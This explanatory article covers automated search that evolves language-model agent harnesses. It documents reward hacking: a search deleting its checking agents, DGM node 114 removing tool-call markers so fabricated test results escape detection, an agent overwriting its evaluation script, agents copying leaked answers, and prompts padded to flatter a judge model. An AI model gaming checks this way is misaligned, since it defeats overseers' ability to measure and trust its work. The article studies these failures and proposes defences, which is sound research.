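# Constraining automated search over agent system designs so that it cannot raise the score at the system's expense

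## How search designs agent systems

In automated design of agent systems, a search program writes and improves the software around a language model. An agent here is a language model that works on a task over many steps, calling tools and reading their output. An agent system is one or more agents plus the code that gives them roles, tools, messages, checks and stopping rules. Engineers have mostly written that code by hand. A search program instead edits the code, runs the edited system on sample tasks, scores the result and keeps the versions that score best.

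An agent system can be organized like a small software team. A coder agent receives a programming task, such as a game of tic-tac-toe, and writes the program. A tester writes tests for it, and a reviewer comments on both the program and the tests. All three can be the same language model with different written instructions (prompts), while ordinary code passes messages between them and decides when to stop. *Automating Algorithm Discovery* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, University of California, Berkeley, December 2025) describes a search that started from a team of this kind.

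The harness is everything in an agent system except the model: the prompts, tools, control flow, memory and checks. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of the source code of eleven coding agents, dates the phrase "harness engineering" to February 2026 and credits the formula "Agent = Model + Harness" to a series of articles from the software company LangChain. In *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems*, Ren, Chen and colleagues (2026) prefer the term "scaffold" to "harness". One practical reason they give for working on the scaffold is that changing it is typically faster than retraining the model and easier to reverse.

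### Three parts and a loop

The usual vocabulary comes from *Automated Design of Agentic Systems* (ADAS; Hu, Lu and Clune, 2024), which treats design as an optimisation problem with three parts.

- The search space is the set of designs that the search can produce, a design being one candidate version of the system. If the program may edit only prompts, then no design with a fourth agent lies in the space, however useful a fourth agent would be.
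- The search algorithm determines how the program moves through that space: which earlier designs it builds on, and how it turns them into new ones.
- The evaluation function runs a candidate and measures it. Most work simply takes accuracy on a set of tasks, though Hu and colleagues note that cost, latency or safety could count too.

The evaluator is the code, tasks and judges that measure a system, and the score is the number it returns. People want a good system, but the search maximises the score, which is a proxy for the system's quality.

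Many search algorithms in this field are evolutionary. One turn of the loop goes like this:

1. The program picks a parent from its store of earlier designs, usually favouring high scorers.
2. It puts the parent's code into a prompt, often with scores and error logs, and a language model writes an edited version.
3. It runs the edited design on the tasks.
4. The evaluator scores the run.
5. The program keeps the new design or discards it, and picks another parent.

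A design's lineage is the chain of earlier designs it was derived from. An edit made early in a lineage passes to every descendant unless a later edit undoes it.

*Inefficiencies of Meta Agents for Agent Design* (2025) gives a version of this loop in ten lines of pseudocode. Running such a loop can be inexpensive. In *Let the Barbarians In*, Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) applied evolutionary search to ten problems in computer systems research, including the design of a multi-agent team. They report that 100 turns on that problem took under two hours and cost at most $15.

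Implementations differ most in which designs they keep. Meta Agent Search, the algorithm in the ADAS paper, keeps almost every design. A "meta agent" (a language model that writes other agents) reads an archive of all designs so far, describes a new idea in words and then implements it as code. It reviews its own draft twice for novelty. If the code crashes during evaluation, the meta agent tries up to five times to repair it. The design then enters the archive with its score, because even a mediocre design may contain an idea that a later one can use. In the run on ARC, a set of visual logic puzzles, the best design combined several kinds of feedback that had first appeared separately in the fifth, eleventh and twelfth rounds.

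In that run, Hu and colleagues used scores on 20 puzzles to guide the search, then measured the resulting designs on 60 others. Tasks that are kept out of the search and used only to test the designs it selects are called held-out tasks. They are a useful precaution because a design can do well on as few as 20 puzzles partly by luck. On other benchmarks, the designs beat hand-made ones by 13.6 points on a reading test and 14.4% on grade-school mathematics. These results are from 2024, and the models used are now old.

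Search does not reliably beat a human designer. Cheng and colleagues list a 7% improvement for the multi-agent problem, but this presumably comes from a single good run. They ran each search three times, and with GPT-5 writing the edits, their best-performing search tool averaged 0.333 on this problem, with a spread of 0.15, while the best human design scored 0.380.

### What the search may edit

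The narrowest search spaces contain only prompt text. PromptBreeder, which Hu and colleagues discuss, mutates an agent's prompts but not its workflow. A wider space includes the workflow, represented as a graph whose nodes are agents or operations and whose edges are the paths between them. GPTSwarm is an early example; *Multi-Agent Design* (2026), a conference talk by Han Zhou, dates it to February 2024. The widest space is program code, which Meta Agent Search uses because code can in principle express any agent system.

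According to *ADIAS* (2026), a restricted search space allows controlled updates but cannot add a module that the initial design lacked, while useful designs may be extremely sparse in the space of arbitrary programs.

OpenEvolve, the tool that the Berkeley group used, sits at the code end of this range but lets the user draw a boundary. Asankhaya Sharma released it in May 2025 as an open-source version of AlphaEvolve, a system from Google DeepMind that improves programs by evolutionary search. The user supplies a starting program, an evaluation function and a configuration file. *OpenEvolve* (2025), the article on the model-sharing site Hugging Face that introduced the tool, describes four components:

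- a sampler, which builds prompts out of past programs and their scores
- a group of language models, which write the edits
- a pool of evaluators
- a database of programs

The article's main example was packing 26 circles into a unit square so that the sum of their radii is as large as possible. The starting program reached a sum of about 1.87. The final program reached 2.634, compared with the 2.635 that Google had reported.

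Two comments in the source file, EVOLVE-BLOCK-START and EVOLVE-BLOCK-END, mark the boundary. The search should evolve the code between them; the rest is there to make that code run. Google Cloud's *AlphaEvolve API reference* makes the same distinction between a mutable block and the "immutable boilerplate" around it. Where the user puts the comments matters a good deal for an agent system. If the list of agents is inside the block, the search can change which agents make up the team.

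OpenEvolve's current documentation describes a more elaborate search than the 2025 article does. OpenEvolve keeps several separate populations, or "islands", and occasionally moves designs between them. It also sorts designs into a grid by traits such as code length and keeps the best one in each cell (a method called MAP-Elites), so that short programs compete only with other short programs. It adds error messages from one run to the prompt for the next. Users can also put a "must not change" list in the standing instructions for the model that makes the edits. The model can ignore this list, so it is weaker than a test that rejects any design that breaks the rule. Cheng and colleagues note that OpenEvolve has no correctness gate by default. ShinkaEvolve, a rival tool, evolves new programs only from correct ones.

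### From single programs to whole harnesses

In 2024, Hu and colleagues' meta agent wrote one function inside a framework of fewer than 100 lines. By 2026, searches often covered the entire harness of a working coding agent. *HarnessCompass* (2026), following earlier work, lists seven types of editable component. Three are structural: tool implementations, sub-agent configurations, and middleware (code that runs between the model's steps). The other four guide the model's behaviour: the system prompt, tool descriptions, memory, and "skills", which are reusable instructions for particular jobs. The model stays fixed. The search starts with only a short prompt and one tool for running shell commands, and has to add everything else.

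The program that makes the edits has grown as well. *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026) calls Meta-Harness, by Lee and colleagues, the seminal work here. The editor in Meta-Harness is a full coding agent (Claude Code running Opus 4.6) that can open the source code, scores and execution records of every earlier candidate. This gives it up to 10 million tokens of diagnostic material per evaluation, about a thousand times what earlier text optimisers used. In *Agentic Harness Engineering* (2026), Lin and colleagues built a search for coding-agent harnesses on the view that progress is limited more by how well the editing agent can see what went wrong than by how capable it is.

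Test-Time Harness Evolution, which *RRSI* (2026) uses for comparison, keeps editing the harness while the system handles new inputs, and an agent judges which version to keep. *The Last Harness You'll Ever Build* (2026) adds an outer loop that rewrites the procedure the inner loop uses to evolve harnesses.

A search that can edit the harness as well as the prompts can do more than weaken the wording of a check. It can also rewrite the tool that performs the check or remove the sub-agent that runs it. *Code as Agent Harness* (2026) therefore recommends that developers treat each harness edit like a code change to a safety-critical runtime, with regression tests and a way to roll it back.

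### Turning failures into a score

A bare pass or fail on each task gives the search little to go on, since it leaves open which part of the team went wrong. The Berkeley group therefore scored designs with MAST, the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy. Mert Cemri and colleagues had introduced it earlier in 2025, in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*. They developed the categories from a close analysis of 150 transcripts and published more than 1,600 annotated ones, from seven multi-agent frameworks. MAST has 14 kinds of failure in three groups:

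- System design. An agent disobeys its role or the task specification, repeats steps, or loses the history of the conversation.
- Misalignment between agents. One agent ignores another's input, fails to ask for a clarification that it needs, or drifts away from the task.
- Verification. The system checks its work incompletely, wrongly or not at all, or claims success without evidence.

A language model reads the transcript of a run and marks each of the 14 as present or absent. Cemri and colleagues turn the marks into a score with the formula

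score = 1 / (1 + n)

where n is the number of failures. A run with no failures scores 1, a run with one failure scores 0.5, and a run with all fourteen scores 1/15. Their starting team of coder, tester and reviewer had 38 failures across six tasks, an average of 6.33, which gives the 0.136 that they report. Whether the team finished the task does not enter this formula. The template that they offer to other developers does include it: one point for completing the task, minus a quarter point for each failure.

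The same count of MAST failures can also mean different things for two designs with different structures. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) points out that MAST came from systems whose agents share one orchestrator and one workspace. Three of its failure types, including loss of conversation history, do not arise when each agent holds its own context.

### The verifier inside and the evaluator outside

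The literature often uses the same name for two different things that check work. A verifier is a component inside the agent system that checks what other components produce, such as the reviewer in the example. In the Berkeley search, an edit at the 22nd iteration added another verifier, a fourth agent that parsed the code and the tests and returned PASS or FAIL. The evaluator is outside the agent system, and it runs and scores the whole design. In the Berkeley set-up, it comprises the programming tasks, the model that marks MAST failures and the formula. Cheng and colleagues and *HarnessCompass* both call this outside scorer a "verifier", so "reliable verifiers" may mean quite different things in different papers.

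The distinction matters because the search may be able to edit the verifier, which is part of the design, but should not be able to edit the evaluator. The verifier is also deployed with the finished system, while the evaluator usually is not. The two are less independent than the definitions suggest, because an evaluator that works from transcripts relies on what the verifier wrote there and has no record of checks the verifier didn't write down.

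Reward hacking, which some papers call "objective hacking", is raising the score without improving what the score was meant to measure. Nobody has to intend it, because a loop that keeps high-scoring designs will keep them even if they score well for a bad reason. For example, when the Berkeley search was allowed to change the make-up of the team, it deleted the checking agents.

One response is to set hard constraints, which a design must meet to be considered at all, whatever its score. Cemri and colleagues give three examples of such rules. A design must not remove verification, must not exceed a maximum number of turns, and must supply evidence. In their template, the program checks each candidate against such rules before running it, and a candidate that fails never receives a score. OpenEvolve now also supports such rules through an optional function that decides whether a new design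 may enter the population.

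## How deleting the checker raised the score

Cemri and colleagues ran their search under two sets of rules. In the first run, the search could change almost everything about the team except the number of agents, and in the second it could change that too. Both runs scored about 0.5, but the first produced a team of four with a new verifier, while the second produced two coders and no agent to check their work.

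### What the search could change

The starting team followed the pattern of MetaGPT, a framework that organises language-model agents like a software company. Its coder, tester and reviewer worked in a fixed order and passed messages through a context that all three could read. They wrote small programs from ProgramDev, a set of tasks such as tic-tac-toe, chess and Sudoku. *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, the paper that introduced MAST, lists 30 such tasks. The Berkeley group deliberately kept them easy, and solutions to all of them are easy to find online, so when a team fails, the likely cause is how its agents work together and not the difficulty of the program.

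The search could edit seven aspects of the design:

- roles, including who has the right to approve work
- routing, meaning which agent talks to which, in what order and with how many retries
- the format of messages and handovers
- memory, for example facts that stay pinned in the context
- tools such as linters and test runners
- verification: when checks happen, what evidence they need and what counts as a pass
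- governance, which is mostly the rules for stopping

Cemri and colleagues deliberately left the number of agents off this list. They also set the hard constraints mentioned earlier, one of which forbade removing verification. Verification is on the list, so the search could presumably strengthen or weaken a check as long as some check remained. They do not say how weak a check can get before it counts as removed.

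An edit survived only if it reduced the relevant kinds of failure while cost and latency stayed within budget.

### The constrained run

Over 46 iterations the score rose from 0.136 to 0.50. Cemri and colleagues single out four edits.

- **Iteration 16: narrower prompts.** The coder's instructions had only told it that it was an expert Python programmer. The new version added that its only job was to produce code, and that it must not plan, review or explain. The reviewer's new prompt told it to give brief comments and not to write full code.
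- **Iteration 22: a fourth agent.** The new agent, SimpleVerifier, returned PASS if three things were true: the code parsed, the tests parsed and contained a test function or an assertion, and the tests mentioned at least one function from the code. It did not run either of them.
- **Iteration 30: addressed messages.** Until then every agent had read everything. Now the coder wrote to the tester only. The reviewer sent work back to the coder and tester if its comments contained the word "fail" or "error", and otherwise passed it on to the verifier.
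- **Iteration 46: a syntax check before the review.** The reviewer first parsed the code and tests, which takes about a millisecond, and put any errors into its prompt before calling the language model, which takes about five seconds.

These look like edits a competent engineer might make. The first addresses language models' common habit of doing extra work nobody asked for. In the starting team, the coder explained its code when it should have been writing it, and the MAST judge marked this as disobeying a role.

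The reviewer's prompt contained only the first 2,000 characters of the program, which is probably too little for a chess game. If the call to the language model failed, the reviewer still passed any program whose syntax was fine.

It is also hard to tell which edits mattered. Cemri and colleagues call the narrower prompts the most impactful change, but elsewhere in the same post they credit the biggest gains to structured verification and explicit communication rather than prompt tweaks.

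The 0.50 is only a count of failures. A coder told not to explain anything leaves a shorter transcript, which gives the judge less to mark as a failure. The code may also have improved, but the score alone cannot show that.

### The run that ended with two coders

In the second run, Cemri and colleagues let the search choose how many agents to use and how to combine them. It started from the same coder, tester and reviewer. The final design had only two agents, one coder followed by another.

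Cemri and colleagues describe this as removing "the verification agent", but both the tester and the reviewer were gone. The score quickly reached about 0.5, level with the constrained run. They report that verification errors disappeared because the component that would have caught failures was gone, and that the resulting code did worse in downstream evaluation.

The two runs differ by more than one rule, although Cemri and colleagues present the change as lifting the limit on the number of agents. The hard constraint against removing verification should by itself have ruled out a team of two coders, so it must have been absent or ineffective in the second run. The limit in the first run also can't have fixed the team at three, since iteration 22 added a fourth agent. It may have only prevented removals, or it may have been an instruction to the model that wrote the edits.

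A rule that fixes only the number of agents would still permit a team of three coders. A rule that requires verification would permit a larger or smaller team, as long as something in it checked the work. The search deleted the checker when neither rule was in place, so the experiment doesn't show which one would be enough for someone copying the safeguard.

### How the deletion could pay

Under the formula 1 / (1 + n), the rise from 0.136 to 0.5 means the average number of failures per run fell from 6.33 to 1. That is about 6.3 times fewer, which Cemri and colleagues round up to seven.

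The formula rewards removing the last few failures far more than removing the first few. Going from seven failures to six adds less than 0.02 to the score. Going from two to one adds 0.17, and removing the last one adds 0.5.

Deleting the checkers should have counted against the team, because two coders who never check anything ought to receive MAST's failure mode 3.2, "no or incomplete verification", in every run. The verification group has only two other modes, premature termination and incorrect verification. Each mode counts at most once per run, so the group can add at most three failures. Even if the deletion had cleared all three, the starting team would still have had 3.33 failures per run and a score of 0.23. For the score to reach 0.5, at least 2.33 other failures per run must also have disappeared.

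The deletion may have added one failure mark and removed several others. This is an inference from the definitions in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, because Cemri and colleagues do not break down the two-coder team's failures by mode.

Six of the 14 failure modes concern interactions between agents: they ignore input, fail to ask for clarification, drift from the task, restart conversations without reason, withhold information, or act in ways that do not match their reasoning.

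Removing the tester and reviewer removes the failures that involve them, such as a coder ignoring a test report, a reviewer overstepping its role by rewriting the program, or an agent verifying incorrectly. The failures that Cemri and colleagues list as typical of the starting team were of this sort. Agents disobeyed their roles, drifted from the task and did not listen to each other. Two coders can still ignore each other, but they have the same simple job and fewer handovers to get wrong.

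Suppose the judge found six faults in a run of the original team: a disobeyed role, drift, ignored input, a repeated step, an incorrect check and an incomplete check. That run would score 1/7, or 0.14. With two coders, the first five faults might disappear, but the sixth would remain because there is no check at all. The score would then be 0.5, about the same as the search's reported score.

Mode 3.2 makes this easier by covering both missing and incomplete verification. A team that checks half its work gets the same single mark as a team that checks none of it. If the original team already had that mark, deleting the remaining checks added nothing to the count. Otherwise, the deletion had to remove at least two other failures to lower the count.

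The judge may instead have stopped marking verification failures because a transcript with no tester or reviewer contains no botched check to mark. This reading is closer to how Cemri and colleagues describe the result. If it is right, the remaining failure per run was of another kind. A breakdown by failure mode would show which of the two happened.

Deleting a verifier will not always reduce the number of failures. Among the hand-built systems in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, those with an explicit verifier generally had fewer failures in total. A good tester can prevent more failures than it adds, although the Berkeley team's tester and reviewer apparently did not do so, at least on six easy tasks and by this count.

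The same paper also found failures in runs that succeeded. Verification failures in particular often did not stop a team from finishing its task, so a low failure count is only loosely related to whether the software works.

### How much weight the result can bear

The experiment comes from a blog post that describes one run under each set of rules. The most important gap is in the downstream result. Cemri and colleagues write that the two coders' programs performed worse, but they do not give a figure, describe the test, or say what the programs were worse than. If the programs were worse than the original team's, the search damaged the system it started with. If they were worse only than the evolved four-agent team's, the two coders might still be as good as the original team, and the search would merely have missed a better design, which is a much less serious failure.

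The 0.50 from the constrained run also looks high beside later results from the same group. Cheng and colleagues averaged 0.333 using OpenEvolve with GPT-5, which corresponds to two failures per run if they used the same formula. With Gemini 3 writing the edits, OpenEvolve averaged only 0.188, and neither of the other two tools they tried reached 0.25. A single run at 0.50 is a bit more than one standard deviation above the GPT-5 average, so it could easily be a lucky run, and so could the two-coder run.

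*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* reports that its language-model judge was 94% accurate against human annotators, with a kappa of 0.77 (agreement corrected for chance, where 1 is perfect). This is respectable for labelling transcripts. But if the 94% applies to each of the 14 marks, the judge gets about 0.84 marks wrong in an average run, and one mark is the difference between a score of 0.5 and 0.33. Mistakes in opposite directions partly cancel out across tasks, but six tasks is a small sample.

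*MAESTRO* (2026), a test suite for multi-agent systems, adds to this doubt. It gave three other judge models the systems' final answers and the correct ones, and the judges sometimes disagreed about which kind of failure had occurred, even with identical inputs and definitions. The study also notes that faulty runs often finish without an error message, so developers who want to count failures have little choice but to rely on such judges.

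None of this casts much doubt on the deletion itself, since the two-coder team's code is available to read. In the second part of *Automating Algorithm Discovery*, which deals with mathematics problems, Kadakia, Cemri and colleagues report that early runs again removed or bypassed verification. It remains uncertain how much harm the deletion did and how often a search of this kind would delete the checker.

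### Why a wider search space can select a worse design

The general argument does not depend on the details of the Berkeley run. Take a narrow search space A and a wider one, B, that contains every design in A and some others. The highest score available in B is at least as high as the highest score in A, because the best-scoring design in A is still available:

max score over B ≥ max score over A

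No such inequality holds for the true quality of the highest-scoring design, which may be better than the old winner or much worse.

Some invented numbers show how this works. Let true quality be the share of finished programs that actually run correctly.

| Design | In the narrow space? | Score | True quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original team of three | Yes | 0.14 | 60% |
| Original team with sharper prompts | Yes | 0.50 | 70% |
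| Two coders | No | 0.56 | 50% |
| Five agents that run every test | No | 0.33 | 90% |

A search of the narrow space selects the team with sharper prompts. Searching the wide space selects the two coders instead, which raises the score by 0.06 but lowers the share of working programs by 20 points. The wide space also contains the best design in the table, the team of five, so widening it did make a real improvement possible. But the search selects by score, and the team of five scores lower because its agents exchange more messages and collect more failure marks.

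The Berkeley result differs slightly from this example because the two searches ended at about the same score. The wider space seems to have let the search reach a similar score through smaller edits, without offering a visibly higher maximum. Removing two agents and adding a coder changes a few lines, whereas SimpleVerifier needed a new class with several checks. An editing model that tries many small changes is likely to find the deletion early.

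The deleted tester may also be difficult to get back. Suppose the two coders average one failure per run, for missing verification, and a later edit restores the tester. That failure disappears, but if the tester introduces two new ones, the score drops from 0.5 to 0.33. The loop then tends to discard the edit, or at least to choose other parents, even if the programs have improved. Tools that keep a varied store of designs are less likely to get stuck this way, though they too report the highest scorer at the end.

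For a wider space to do harm in the way that the table describes, three conditions have to hold.

1. The method of scoring stays the same. If the developers widen the space and also improve the evaluator, the old and new maxima are no longer comparable.
2. The search selects by score and is good enough to find the misleading design. The inequality concerns the best score that exists in the space, and a search with 46 iterations may come nowhere near it. A larger space can even slow a search down. On a load-balancing problem, Cheng and colleagues found that free access to a high-level programming library led to trivial speed-ups from swapping in library functions, and they recommend restricting such access so that the search has to look for new algorithms.
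3. At least one of the added designs scores as well as the old winner, or better, while being worse in fact.

Developers can do the most about the third condition, and it often fails. If every added design scores below the current winner, the selection does not change. If a higher score always means higher quality throughout the wider space, the new winner is at least as good as the old one.

Another problem from Cheng and colleagues comes close to that second case. The task was to run a computing job before a deadline at the lowest cost, using cloud machines that are cheap but can be withdrawn at any moment. The evaluator simulated each policy on records of when such machines had been available. It measured the savings directly and treated any policy that missed a deadline as invalid. GEPA, another of the search tools, replaced a fixed formula with a policy that tracks how stable the supply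 of cheap machines has been. The new policy saved 6% more on average than the best published one when tested on the full set of records. The search had used a 30% sample of them.

In that problem, the simulator calculates the cost outside the policy, so a policy cannot raise its score by leaving out the part that reports the cost. Giving the search more freedom to rewrite the policy therefore carries little risk of the Berkeley kind. The remaining risk is mostly that the records do not resemble future conditions.

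Most scores for agent systems lie somewhere between these two examples. They follow quality fairly well for some designs and badly for others, and there is a simple bound on how much harm that can do. Put score and quality on the same scale and suppose that they never differ by more than ε for any design in the wide space. Let w be the design with the highest score and b the design with the highest quality. Then:

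quality(w) ≥ score(w) − ε ≥ score(b) − ε ≥ quality(b) − 2ε

The first and last steps use the limit on the difference, and the middle one holds because w has the highest score. So the selected design is at most 2ε worse than the best design available, or at most 0.10 worse if ε is 0.05.

The bound only helps if ε covers every design the search can reach, including ones no engineer would have written. A developer who compares score with quality on a dozen sensible teams, all with a tester, might find a small difference and conclude that the score is safe. That estimate no longer applies once the search can remove the tester. In the invented table, the sharper-prompt team's score is 0.20 below its quality and the two coders' score is 0.06 above theirs. These errors are enough to reverse the teams' order, even though the two coders' score is more accurate.

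## Other ways a search gains score without improving the system

The Berkeley search raised its score by deleting the agents that checked the work. A search can also leave every agent in place and gain score through an edit somewhere else. The documented cases differ in what the search changes or exploits:

- the log in which the evaluator looks for faults
- the output, so that it passes a weak scoring rule
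- the grader's own code
- the answers that the system can get hold of while it works
- the wording of the output, so that it suits the model that grades it

A safeguard that stops one of these often does nothing about another.

### Removing the signal that reveals a fault

*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a coding agent that rewrites its own code. Like Meta Agent Search, the Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM) keeps an archive of designs, but each parent creates the next design by editing itself. The best version solved 50% of the tasks in SWE-bench, a set of real software issues, up from 20% for the first version.

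Zhang and colleagues also used the same search to try to remove a fault in the agents. When the context grew very long, the underlying model (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) sometimes stopped calling tools and wrote out an imaginary call and its result as plain text. In one log it listed six passing tests that it had never run. *The Darwin Gödel Machine*, a shorter account from Sakana AI, one of the organisations behind the project, explains that the invented log stays in the agent's context, and the agent later treats its code as having passed the tests.

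To detect this, the harness wrote markers into the log whenever a tool really ran. A checking function searched the model's plain text for those markers, since finding them there meant that the model was imitating a call. Each design ran on three tasks. On each task, it earned one point if the log contained no invented tool use, and a second if it also used tools in every call to the model. The design's score was its average over the three tasks.

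The search ran for 150 iterations. The second-best design, node 96, scored 1.67, which is five of the six available points. Its ancestors had first improved the logging of tool calls and then tried several remedies. One remedy deleted an invented call from the output when the harness detected that no tool had run. This is fairly close to cheating, because it removes the text that the checking function looks for. But it also keeps the false result out of the agent's later steps, which is a real improvement, and Zhang and colleagues count node 96 as an honest solution.

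Node 114 scored a perfect 2.0 after only two edits. The second removed the markers from the log and recorded tool calls in a different format, which a code comment described as "structured". The checking function then had nothing left to detect, but the model was still inventing results.

Zhang and colleagues had told the agent not to change the markers. They had also hidden the checking functions from it, because it cheated more often when it could see them, though they don't report how much more often. Hiding the functions probably helps, but node 114 appeared even though they were hidden.

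A harness that wrote the markers from code outside the search space would have blocked this edit. A hard constraint would also have blocked it, by making each design perform one known tool call before scoring and rejecting any design whose markers were missing. Requiring every design to contain a verifier would not have helped, since node 114 could have kept any number of reviewers and still lost the markers. Held-out tasks would not have exposed the edit either, because the same checking function would have found no markers on them. Sakana AI credits the discovery to the archive, which let people trace every change.

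### Passing a weak scoring rule

*Harmony Harness* (Yu, Miculicich and colleagues, 2026) evolved harnesses for writing secure code. In one of its benchmarks, SecRepoBench, a piece of code is removed from a real C or C++ project and the system has to fill the gap. Unit tests check whether the result works, and a proof-of-concept exploit (an attack that succeeds against a known flaw) checks whether it is secure. On the 30 tasks used for the search, the starting harness passed both checks 46.7% of the time. For one variant of the search, the reported rate was 100%.

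Yu and colleagues read the winning harness's runs and found that its code was not secure. According to their appendix, two settings distinguished this variant from the others. The model that wrote the edits could read the grader's raw error output, and the search accepted any new design whose functional pass rate did not fall, regardless of security.

The appendix does not describe the trick, but the most likely explanation is that each exploit tests one known attack, so code can withstand it while staying vulnerable to others. An editing model that is given the errors from the same 30 tasks in every round can learn to get past those attacks.

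This happened with every protection switched on. The runs took place in isolated containers, and the program restored the scoring files after each edit, so locking the grader does not prevent it. Adding the security score to the acceptance rule would not be enough either, because that score was itself wrong. A check on new tasks, with exploits the editing model has never seen, would be much more likely to work, and Yu and colleagues recommend one. They write that none of the security carried over, though they give no held-out score for this design.

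A search can also exploit a weak rule in a part of the evaluator that people don't usually think of as scoring, such as the parser. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) reports on several months of running loops that rewrite prompts for contract review, compliance checks and code assessment. One early loop was meant to reduce the average distance between a model's 1-to-5 code ratings and reference ratings. An edit replaced the whole scoring guide with a placeholder. The model then returned prose without ratings, and the evaluator's parser filled in a 3 for each missing rating. A constant 3 was closer to the reference than the original ratings were, so the average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92 and the selection step promoted the placeholder prompt.

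A hard constraint that rejects any design with unreadable output would have stopped this. Held-out tasks probably would not have helped, because a constant rating of 3 is likely to score about as well on new code with similar ratings.

Rules like these may be common in search benchmarks. *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens* (2026) examined five scorers and found that three accept programs that skip most of the task. In another case, a simulator priced plans for moving data across a network but took the link details from the submitted plan, so it priced a plan with false details at a fraction of its true cost. Rerunning the simulator gives the same wrong price, so the only way to catch the error is to compare the plan's network with the real one.

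Developers can look for such loopholes before a search begins, with limited success. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of people using AlphaEvolve, describes a critique agent that checked each experiment's set-up against a list of known exploits. It caught many common exploits in advance, but new ones still often appeared during the search. For example, one user's program redefined what the length of a list meant.

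### Editing the grader

Yu and colleagues also tested what happens if the search can write to the files that score it. They removed the container and the step that restores protected files. The agent immediately targeted the evaluation script, and the run then reported 100% on every measure. They describe this as a deliberate test and don't say how often they repeated it, but one run is enough to show that a search with this access can raise its score this way.

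The remedy is to keep the grader where the search cannot edit it. Other safeguards do little here. Held-out tasks would also get 100% if the same altered script graded them, and a verifier inside the system cannot affect a script that ignores the system's output.

The perfect scores in this test and the previous case look the same on a results page. In the previous case the grader was intact and the exploits did fail against the code, but here the score is unrelated to the code.

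If only a comment marks code as off limits, the search may still change it. *Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution* (2026) used OpenEvolve to find rules for discarding parts of a language model's working memory. OpenEvolve did not enforce its block markers when the editing model submitted changes as small replacements, and the default prompt for such changes did not mention the markers. At iteration 1264, the search used this gap to alter code that was meant to stay fixed.

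An earlier exploit in the same project was a program that did nothing useful. The evaluator did not enforce a rule about the program's output, so it accepted the program. The researchers discarded the program from iteration 1264 and instead reported one from iteration 1073, which came from a different lineage that happened not to change the fixed code.

### Finding the answers

Some of Wahi's agents had tools for reading files and worked in folders that still held results from earlier evaluations, including the expected answers. Agents copied those answers and scored 100% on a suite of 47 contract cases. With the files and tools removed, the same system scored 68.1%. Across six suites, the runs with access all scored 100%, while the runs without access scored between 35.3% and 88.9%.

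The agents revealed that they were cheating when they passed a badly written case. Its expected answer treated an ordinary full stop as a serious violation, so no system could have passed it honestly.

The 31.9-point gap on the contract suite may overstate the cheating somewhat. The clean runs removed the file tools as well as the answers, and some agents had instructions to read a reference file before starting. Wahi reports that four cases in one clean baseline timed out for this reason until a prompt edit fixed the problem.

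A fault in the test environment can let agents copy answers like this without any edit to the design. A search then builds the copying into the design, because any prompt that encourages agents to look around the folder will score higher. Isolation prevents this. *Evo-Bench* (2026), for example, gives each run a version of the task with the answers and scoring fields removed. Locking the grader doesn't prevent copying, because the grader correctly marks a copied answer as right. A locked verifier would also tend to approve the answer.

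An editing model can also write the answers into the design. Yu and colleagues ran the DGM on their security benchmark and repeatedly got designs that assumed the bugs typical of the search tasks. One design treated every task as the same kind of memory error in code that decodes text. Isolating the runs does not prevent this, because the editing model needs to see failures to fix them.

Held-out tasks are the right tool here if they differ enough from the search tasks. The DGM's designs gained 20 points of security on the search tasks but none on tasks with unfamiliar types of crash. Yu and colleagues' method gained 36.6 points on the search tasks and 20 on the unfamiliar ones. The comparison is their own, but the DGM's loss is hard to explain except by overfitting.

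Even when the expected answers haven't leaked, a search can damage the system by fitting answers that are wrong. A bug in Wahi's data pipeline labelled some contracts as compliant when human reviewers had found violations. In one case, the system correctly reported that required tax clauses were missing, but the evaluator marked this as a false alarm. The search then removed the tax rules from the prompt so that the system would agree with the label. A lock on the tax rules would have blocked the edit. Held-out cases would not have revealed the problem if the same bug had mislabelled them, so someone needs to check the labels.

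### Matching the judge's wording

In Wahi's compliance suites, a system has to say whether a clause breaks the rules, quote the relevant passage and explain its reasoning. A judge model compares the explanation with one from a human reviewer. The search found that the judge was more likely to pass explanations containing certain terms, and it edited the prompt so that every explanation began with a standard passage full of them. The share of explanations that passed rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but Wahi reports that the system became no more precise at finding violations.

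The incidents the paper reports are specific and believable, but the percentages are rough. No single set of fewer than 65 cases can give both 23.1% and 80.0%, and the suites that score explanations have at most 19 cases each. The two rates must therefore either pool several suites or cover different cases. The paper also has only one author, reports single runs of one model family, and comes with no public code or data.

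Most structural safeguards would let this edit through, because it touches no protected file, removes no check and produces output in the right format. Wahi writes that held-out cases detect flagrant examples of it after the fact. That seems doubtful if the same judge grades them, because it would presumably give higher scores for the same terms on new cases. Held-out cases would help more if a different judge or a human reader graded them.

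Another option is to reject an edit that improves the explanations without improving the decisions, which Wahi's suites score separately against human labels. This would have stopped the standard passage. It would also reject edits that really do make the explanations clearer, so a developer who cares about the explanations would lose those improvements.

### Why inheritance makes it worse

An agent that cheats on a single task produces one false result, but *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (2026) points out that an exploit written into the design passes to every design descended from it. For the same reason, *Auditing Harness Tampering in Self-Improving Agents* (2026) argues that auditors should examine the edits between iterations as well as the agent's conduct on each task.

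Some simple arithmetic shows the difference. Suppose that one edit in a hundred adds an exploit and that no later edit removes it. A design made by one edit then has a 1% chance of containing an exploit. For a design at the end of a lineage of 50 edits, the chance is

1 − 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 39%

The search favours exploits because they raise the score. *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens* found that the 69 highest-ranked programs in the worst run on a transaction-scheduling problem all used the same exploit. More than a third of all candidates had reached that exploit's score.

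How quickly an exploit spreads depends on how the search picks parents. The DGM picks parents roughly in proportion to their scores and favours designs with few children so far, so node 114 would have had only a modest advantage over node 96. A search that always edits its best design would have built every later design on node 114. No legitimate design could have displaced it, because 2.0 was the maximum score.

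Some exploits also hide later faults. Every descendant of node 114 would lack the markers unless an edit restored them, so the evaluator could not detect new cases of invented tool use in them. In the DGM, each design also writes the next edit, so a design that relies on an invented test log may install an edit it has never tested.

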